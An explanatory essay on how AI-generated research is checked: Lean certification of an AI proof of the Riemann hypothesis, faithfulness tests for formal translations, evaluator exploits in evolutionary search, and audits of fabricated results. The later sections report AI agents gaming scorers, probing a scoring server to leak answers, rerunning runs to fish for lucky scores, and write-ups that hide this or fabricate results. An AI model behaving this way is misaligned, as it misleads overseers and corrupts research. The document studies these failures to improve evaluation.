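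Matching the formal statement to the Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Since *n* starts at 0, −2(*n* + 1) gives exactly the trivial zeros. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain everything Alpöge claims and the other 175,185 serve only to prove it.

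A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using Buzzard's questions as criteria:

| Possible problem | How people checked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's definition | Correct |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
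| The code proves something else | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| The proof exploits a kernel bug | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted results on the day of the release. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, to make sure that nobody had altered the library the proof relies on. Nanoda accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes. Con-leche checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Lean4lean accepted all but five files at first. Those five hit its default limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

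Two older checkers stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche handled the same definition. Reporting only that a checker "did not pass" a proof could therefore mislead readers, because it doesn't distinguish a rejection from a check that ended without a verdict.

The independent kernels checked an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte data file. Compiling Lean code means running some of it, so malicious code could in principle interfere with a checker on the same machine. Because the export contains nothing to run, a false proof would have had to get past kernels written by different people in different programming languages, including one with a proof of its own reliability.

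Mathematicians at other universities could repeat all this without relying on Anthropic. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, with published scripts. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, which at about 76,000 lines is less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all accepted it. The shorter proof leaves far less code in which a bug could go unnoticed, though it is not a fully independent confirmation because it rewrites the same argument.

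After these checks there is no serious doubt that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms. The certificate covers exactly the statements in the files. Alpöge proved both the original hypothesis and a version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland points out that "generalised Riemann hypothesis" refers here only to that family. A reader who takes the phrase more broadly would think more had been proved than was.

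### Extracting a proof that people can read

The certificate only partly answers the last of the four general questions about research, whether a result is new and worth having. The theorem is certainly new, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether it was true for over 150 years. But they also hoped that a proof would teach them something about prime numbers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave a figure of over 250,000, but later called that figure a joke.

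In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they are. A result about the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid, comes first because it has both a readable proof and a Lean version. The Riemann proof comes last. The ranking does not measure certainty, since by late November mathematicians had better evidence for the Riemann proof than for almost any theorem they understood well.

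Several mathematicians started to extract a readable argument within days. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On its own, the guide is therefore a conditional proof, and readers need the Lean code for the rest.

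*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the argument into 14 components, each linked to the code. Two of the three main stages are well understood. The difficulty lies mostly in the other, an estimate of sums over prime numbers that draws on several areas of modern number theory. Readers can at least learn from this breakdown where the new ideas must be.

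*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Friedman, 2026) gives a more philosophical reason for wanting proofs that people can read. Mathematicians improve their understanding by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they fail. For example, a person might see that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a third. Lean automates the sceptic's part of this process, but someone who merely accepts its result gains none of the insight. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority.

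The objection is about understanding and is no reason to doubt the theorem. The authority is also unusually open, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks. Most mathematicians already accept theorems outside their own field that have long proofs because colleagues have read them, and an outsider would find that reading much harder to repeat than a machine check.

OpenAI's papers have a milder version of the same problem. They are written in prose, but Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) find in *oai-math-revised* that the papers can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. The group has invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. Incomplete citations also make it harder to tell whether a result was already known, which proof assistants don't check.

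### A correct translation of a wrong proof

Alpöge published only code, which nobody could confuse with a written argument. Many other AI results come as a paper with a Lean version, and readers may assume that the Lean version shows the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version may give no support to the written proof.

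One of their examples needs only school algebra. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The written proof relies on factorising the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. Both steps are wrong, because the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to turn the written argument into Lean, it found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. The Lean code proves the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

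This happens because the AI drafts a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, then compiles and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process tests whether the final proof follows the original reasoning. If the original contains a mistake, a faithful translation cannot compile, so the AI can succeed only by proving the theorem some other way.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in a much harder case, OpenAI's September 2026 result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the Lean version has a different estimate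 of the effect of pressure and proves it by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that readers still need to check the written proof. The code is enough for a physicist who needs to know only whether solutions can blow up, but not for a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives in another paper, because Lean has checked only the weaker version.

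Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee faithful translation. Resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no computer can solve in general. But this result is about the worst case, and people can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did so themselves, although they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

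### Testing whether a translation is faithful

The most common way to compare a formal statement with its source is to ask another AI system whether they match. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds two mechanical tests. The numerical test checks whether both sides of a formula agree at sample points. The vacuity test looks for theorems that are only vacuously true, for example by replacing a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still compiles, it did not depend on the original conclusion.

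They came up with the vacuity test after one of their AI's translations failed. A standard reference work lists the zeros of a certain function in order of increasing distance from the origin, but the AI's translation put them in order of increasing real part. No such list can exist, because the zeros' real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The theorem therefore began from contradictory assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof compiled, and every AI judge in the study accepted the translation as faithful.

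Mei and Douglas tested their combined method, which includes AI judges, on three collections of translations that people had already labelled as correct or incorrect. The table compares it with a single AI judge, GPT-5.5:

| Collection | Accepted translations that are wrong: combined method | Accepted translations that are wrong: AI judge | Correct translations flagged: combined method | Correct translations flagged: AI judge |
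|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method misses fewer errors than the AI judge but raises many more false alarms. On special functions, it caught 284 of the 289 incorrect translations (98%), while the AI judge caught 261 (90%). But it also flagged nearly half of the correct translations, which someone then has to check. These percentages would differ in ordinary use, since 61% of the translations in this collection were wrong, partly because Mei and Douglas had added deliberate mistakes.

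The numerical test can also show that the source is wrong. One problem in the graduate collection stated a bound that fails for the exponential function, as a calculation near 0 shows. The Lean version was a faithful translation of this false statement, and all the AI judges approved it. But the test cannot handle many statements about limits or infinite sums, and it may miss a translation that applies to a smaller range of numbers than the original.

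These tests apply to the statement of a theorem. Checking a whole written proof in Lean means translating each step, and the translation has to preserve any mistakes. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, showing in Lean that A implies C does not confirm either step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a proof into small steps and uses Lean's verdict on a step only if an AI judge rates the translation as faithful. On 350 olympiad problems, this method correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% when the same AI model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Faithful translation clearly helps, but nearly one in five verdicts on the olympiad problems was still wrong, so these verdicts are far less reliable than a Lean certificate.

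*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and returns feedback in plain English. Students used it in a linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley, and experts then reviewed 137 proofs from 23 sessions. The system very rarely passed a faulty proof, but it was less reliable on correct ones. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, or about 27% in total.

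The experts also judged whether each step had kept its meaning in translation, which matters most for incorrect steps. The meaning had changed in 22 of 117 incorrect steps (nearly a fifth), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones (about 2%). The most common reason was that the system corrected mistakes despite instructions to preserve them, a problem that Bastounis and colleagues describe. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, so that two matrices no longer had compatible sizes. The Lean statement would then not compile, so the system would correct the mistake.

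Some of LeanSide's other errors may not carry over to research. Guo and colleagues chose fast, weaker AI models so that students would not have to wait, and gave the models a library of expected solution steps. As a result, unusual but valid approaches often failed. The students were a useful safeguard because they read the system's interpretation of each step in English. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful interpretations. An author can often recognise a misreading without knowing Lean.

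### How often prose proofs are wrong

Most mathematical papers have no formal version, so readers have to find the errors. Researchers have begun to measure how many there are. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) reports a study of papers on the preprint site arXiv. An AI model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its seriousness.

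The model reported major errors (ones that require reworking a central claim) in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Smaller problems also became less common, and the share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%.

The lower figure for major errors represents just two papers out of 137. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer such papers only about 1% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Gehrunger favors the explanation that some authors now check their drafts with AI and fix what it finds. Another possibility is that more of the papers are partly AI-written, and that an AI model has more trouble finding mistakes in AI-written arguments.

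Both explanations suggest that the number of errors fell by less than measured. If authors check drafts with one AI model and researchers then measure errors with a similar one, the remaining errors are mostly those that both models miss. The number of detected errors then falls partly because the test catches a smaller share of errors. It would help to have human experts, or a very different AI system, examine a sample of papers from both periods.

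A search for counterexamples also cannot detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, such as the one in the school-algebra example. The share of papers with a serious flaw in the proof could therefore be much higher than 6%.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's release of 722 papers, three of which OpenAI has retracted because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which is consistent with formal checking preventing such errors. But three retractions among the 400 or so papers without code do not show that their error rate is under 1%, because nobody has read all of those papers closely, and the number of retractions can only rise as more people read them.

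Reading a proof is still slow, even when the result is important. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting the proof, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

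## Research judged by a score

Computers can also check research that contains no proof, if the result is a number they can compute. Examples include an algorithm's running time, a model's error rate, and an AI system's percentage score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Carlsmith calls this number-go-up work. The program that computes the number, called an automatic evaluator, can score thousands of attempts without supervision, so AI systems can search for better results by trial and error.

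### The search loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes what a user gives it: a description of the problem, a simple initial program, and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The system then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

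1. **Propose.** A language model sees some earlier programs and suggests changes to the code.
2. **Run.** The system compiles and runs each new program.
3. **Score.** The evaluator gives each program a number.
4. **Keep.** The best correct programs go into a database, and later proposals build on them.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for example by evolving several populations separately, so that one early success does not crowd out every other idea. The search can work even when most of the language model's proposals are bad, because those score badly and drop out. Ding and colleagues consider such discoveries easier to audit than most AI research, since they are judged by a test that anyone can run rather than by the model's own assessment.

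Google DeepMind has applied AlphaEvolve to scheduling in data centres, circuits for AI chips, the training of language models and matrix multiplication. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists these uses and adds that such systems can work only in fields that have evaluators. Clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack a cheap, clear evaluator.

Other groups soon built open-source versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *AgentDiscover* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's model only makes proposals inside a loop that people designed, whereas some newer systems let a coding agent run the search itself. The results can be useful. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that a system called TTT-Discover improved a small graphics-processor program used in AlphaFold, which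 predicts protein structures. Its version beat the best human one by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and thought it used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better.

### Exploiting the evaluator

A score can be computed correctly and still mislead, because the evaluator may not check everything that people care about. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its comparison of three evolutionary search methods. One task was to schedule 100 transactions so that all finish as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + *m*), where *m* is the time the whole schedule takes.

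The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. A program found by the method AdaEvolve scheduled only one transaction. Its time of 46 gave a score of 21,277, about four times any earlier result. The best program from a second method, OpenEvolve, scored 4,973 by dropping about 45 transactions from one of three workloads. The best program from the third method, EvoX, scored lowest, at 4,386, although it was the only one of the three that scheduled every transaction.

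Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit, so someone who ran the method once would have had a 5% chance of seeing it. More searching finds better programs and also more mistakes in the evaluator.

People tend to notice a score that is four times too high. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers inspected programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written for a cloud-computing task. One program searched for the scoring function at runtime so that it could test solutions and pick the one with the highest score. Legitimate programs reached about 0.01, and programs that exploited the scoring generally passed 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. A cutoff like this also discards any real breakthrough and misses small exploits. For example, OpenEvolve's incomplete schedule scored only 13% more than EvoX's complete one.

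Exploits do more damage inside a search loop than in a single test. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs, which then inherit its exploit. In the paper's system, Vesper, a second AI agent reads each candidate's code and prevents suspected exploits from being used to produce new programs. This helps only if the second agent can recognise an exploit, so its recall and precision matter, as with any reviewer. Repairing the evaluator is more reliable, and some repairs are easy, such as counting the transactions in a schedule, but people can repair only the faults they know about.

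### The best of many noisy attempts

Even when nobody exploits anything, many scores depend partly on luck, both in the choice of test questions and in the training itself.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a model, none of which makes any difference, and measures each variant with a standard error of one point. (A model that answers 80% of 1,600 questions correctly has about this much uncertainty.) Some variants will look better than they are and others worse. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than it is. The size of the illusion depends on how many variants the agent tries:

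| Useless variants tried | Expected apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points |

An ordinary significance test will not reveal the problem if it ignores the failed attempts. A single useless variant has only a 0.6% chance of appearing to gain 2.5 points or more, so a gain that large looks like strong evidence of a real improvement. But among 100 useless variants, the chance that at least one appears to gain that much is about 46%.

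A fresh held-out test removes the illusion. The researcher chooses the winner using the first test, then scores it once on questions that played no part in the choice. The gain on those questions should be zero, give or take the usual point of error. If the researcher then tries another 100 variants and uses the same held-out questions to choose between the winners, the illusion returns, because those questions have become part of the search.

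It is still sensible to pick the highest scorer. Suppose instead that the changes have real effects, some good and some bad, which average zero and vary about as much as the noise. The highest-scoring of 100 variants will then look about 3.5 points better than the original model but actually be about 1.8 points better. A paper that reports the score used to pick it will therefore overstate the gain by about a factor of two.

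Some scores can be measured exactly, such as how well a set of circles fills a square, so luck doesn't inflate the score of the best of 1,000 arrangements. The number of attempts still matters when researchers compare search methods. Oved and colleagues ran each of three methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On a task about moving data between cloud servers, one method, EvoX, ranked last by its typical single run but first by the best of its 40 runs. Papers in this field usually report one run, or at most three, so their comparisons may be wrong about which method is best.

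The comparison should also include how much computation each method used. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), asking a model for many independent answers can often match an evolutionary search while using far less text. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts each method had, but this information is often missing. Only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

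### Trying to match a human invention

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a test in which agents knowingly took advantage of noise. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

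For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns from a single number for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, points out that many tasks also give feedback in words, such as an error message that explains why a program crashed. SDPO turns that feedback into a much more detailed training signal.

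On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that did not come from the technique, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from existing methods that it had access to.

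Both models had inflated their scores. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Their transcripts show they knew this would make the scores misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

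The write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the statements were not directly untrue. A reader with only the write-up could not have corrected for the reruns, because it left out how many there had been. Epoch AI's staff could, because they had the transcripts, but they had to check every result.

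Newer models probably did better because their training data included the SDPO paper, which makes their scores hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" and got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it never credited. Its score is evidence of how well it can implement a known idea, not of whether it can invent one. Even so, it did not match the paper's result.

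The test involved a single human invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another one. The models tested also already have successors. The lesson from the misleading write-ups will probably last longer, because any researcher under pressure to raise a score has the same reason to rerun an experiment until it comes out well.

### When the test leaks into the search

A test can lose its value even if its answers are kept on a separate computer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the alignment research problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

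The measure of success was "performance gap recovered", defined as (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*), where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% with the weak model's labels and 80% with correct ones, the strong model has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

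Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset that records which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned only a score.

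That was enough to reveal individual answers, because an agent could change its prediction for one question, leave the others alone and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this behaviour only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

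Agents also trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Repeating this cycle carries the luck in each round's selection into the next round.

Other agents avoided the problem they were supposed to solve. On a mathematics dataset, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. They also found a way to group solutions by the AI model that had written them, since some models were right more often than others. The researchers had tried hard to remove such shortcuts and had predicted none of these. Anthropic states in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, that it detected and disqualified these entries.

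A held-out test would not necessarily have caught the shortcuts. It filters out lucky results, because luck does not carry over to new questions, but a pattern in the data may well carry over. On the mathematics and coding datasets, methods that relied on such patterns also did well on test questions that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training questions, so someone had to look at how the methods worked to find the shortcuts.

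### Whether the gains carried over

The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and coding. They could adjust only the methods' numerical settings. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code.

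These results are good evidence that the top method did not depend on leaked answers or lucky runs on the chat dataset. They also show how much a gain can shrink in a new setting.

A larger-scale test was less successful. The team applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and measured an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the fuller account by Wen and colleagues, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97. The test therefore leaves open whether the top method would have worked. The team also suspects that its way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods cannot work in practice, but the 0.97 result does not establish that they do.

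A follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026 is more encouraging. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still helped on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit based on long conversations. The audit differs in form from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, so a trick specific to those benchmarks would be less likely to pass it.

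### When the number is the goal

A score is more useful for judging research when people want the measured result itself. An engineer who needs a program to run faster can time it on the machine that will run it and check its outputs. If it is faster and correct, it doesn't matter whether the AI system understood why the change worked or how many attempts it needed. The score cannot show that the idea is new, as the copied methods in Epoch AI's test illustrate. It also cannot show that the paper describes the program accurately, so someone has to compare the paper with the code.

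Companies often want several things from a method, but an agent that optimises one score has no incentive to protect anything the score leaves out. Wen and colleagues point out that a training method also has to use hardware efficiently and fit in with a company's existing systems. Sol's technique lost over half of its apparent gain once Epoch AI accounted for training time and excluded the lucky reruns.

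In safety research, a score usually measures a substitute for what researchers want to know. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with capabilities research, where developers can generally measure what they want, change the training and measure again. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI system just to count how often it causes harm, so safety researchers measure something related. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took the place of human supervisors, and one with four billion took the place of a superhuman AI. A score of 0.97 shows that the larger model learned very well from the smaller one on that dataset. Concluding that people could supervise a superhuman system in the same way requires a further argument that the two situations are similar enough.

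Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without overfitting to the peculiarities of a test. They recommend giving agents several datasets from different fields during the search, then testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

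## Computational experiments, checked against their code and logs

An automatic evaluator checks one number, but a paper about a computer experiment may report dozens and describe how the researchers obtained them. The evidence for both is in the code, the logs it writes as it runs, and the raw outputs. The paper only summarises that record and can leave out something important, as in Epoch AI's test.

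A fabrication is a reported method or result that the code, logs or data do not support. The term covers honest mistakes, such as a mistyped table entry, as well as deceit, such as a simulated experiment presented as a real one. People also publish unsupported results; coding errors have led to some in economics papers. Several groups have measured how often fabrications occur in AI-produced research.

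### Following one number from the table to the code

In 2025, a conference called Agents4Science took submissions whose main authors were AI systems. One submission reported in a table that a method called BiCA succeeded in 85.5% of attempts (± 4.5 points), and its text defined success as reaching the goal within a set number of steps. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the 85.5% figure was fabricated, which can be detected only from the code.

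A reader can start by comparing the results table with the rest of the paper, which catches some faults without the code or logs. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) mentions a claim of "sub-millisecond latency" in a paper whose own results table gave 7.9 milliseconds. But a reader would have no reason to question BiCA's 85.5%, which is a plausible success rate.

The next step is to look for the number in the logs. In another paper that Chen and colleagues checked, a table reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the saved results file had 2.2. Sometimes the number is in the logs but belongs to a different run. For BiCA, this step would probably reveal no problem, since running the evaluation script does produce success rates near 85%.

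A reader can find the fault by opening the script. It adds random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85 and never checks whether any attempt reached the goal. Rerunning the script would give similar numbers, so a reproduction would seem to confirm the result.

Code may run a real experiment that differs from the one described in the paper, as when Trehan and Chopra's agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. The reader therefore also has to compare the code with the methods section. The agent usually produced the logs too, so a suspicious reader has to rerun the code instead of trusting the saved files.

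### ScientistOne's four checks

Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, turned this kind of tracing into an audit with four parts:

- **Score.** The auditors rerun the submitted program and compare the result with the score in the paper. The two may differ by 1%, or by three standard deviations of the evaluator's own random variation if that is larger. For example, if repeated runs average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 40, a reported score within 3% passes.
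- **Task specification.** AI judges read the program to see whether it breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring code. The majority decides.
- **References.** A program looks up each reference in several academic databases, and an AI model compares the details.
- **Method and code.** AI judges compare the methods section with the program. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

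The team applied the audit to 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems that all ran on the same AI model. The papers were about problems in computer systems, such as scheduling transactions. The score check leaves out one problem because its score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke task rules | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
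|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

A good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others. DeepScientist's scores were nearly all accurate, but a fifth of its references did not exist and two thirds of its papers described the wrong algorithm.

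The same failure can also have different causes. AI Scientist-v2 and AutoResearchClaw each failed the score check seven times. In four of AI Scientist-v2's failures, the paper gave the score of a different version of the program from the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing helper files, a scoring program that differed from the official one, and random variation. Someone who saw only that each system passed 5 of 12 checks might accuse both of misreporting, when AutoResearchClaw's main fault was incomplete or incompatible code.

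AutoResearchClaw misdescribed its methods because the part of the system that writes the paper has no information about how the program works. It makes up names and descriptions of algorithms from other details of the experiment. ScientistOne checks each claim in a draft against its source, but it missed a false description in one paper. The paper attributed its results to "LLM-guided evolutionary search", although the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

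The comparison favours ScientistOne because the same team designed both it and the audit. AI Scientist-v2 was at a particular disadvantage because its instructions are written for training machine-learning models. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule-breaking to the mismatch between those instructions and the tasks, and they advise leaving it out of comparisons on the second and fourth checks.

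People confirmed every problem that the first three checks reported and a sample of the verdicts from the fourth, so we can judge the audit's precision much better than what it missed. AI-Researcher's one rule-breaking program rearranged values within the rows of a data table, which ruined the columns but raised the score. A DeepScientist program did the same, but it passed because only two of the five AI judges objected.

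### FabScore's count of fabrications

FabScore examines every numerical result in a paper, not just the main score. A coding agent first lists the numbers in the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a separate claim. It then reads the code and logs for contradictions. If that does not settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers:

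| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The agent cannot settle the claim | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code runs a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The paper's number differs from the one the code produced | 3.0% |

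The last three verdicts add up to 21.2%, or 1,479 claims. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% (about 177) contradicted logs or other files that the system had already saved. The system could have avoided these by reading its own files before writing the paper. But they make up only 12% of all the fabricated claims. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a claim with several faults counts only under the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result. Still, someone who checked only the logs would have missed most of the fabrications. The most common kind of experiment fabrication, at 45%, was replacing part of the experiment with a fixed or simulated value, as with BiCA.

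The papers came from very different sources:

| Source | Claims verified | Claims not settled | Claims fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
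| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones if we count only fabricated claims, but the agent could not settle over two thirds of the claims in the accepted papers. Of the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated. The agent found at least one fabrication in 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%), even though people had helped produce them. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims in the conference's papers, mostly because they noticed contradictions in the text. They rarely mentioned a mismatch with the code.

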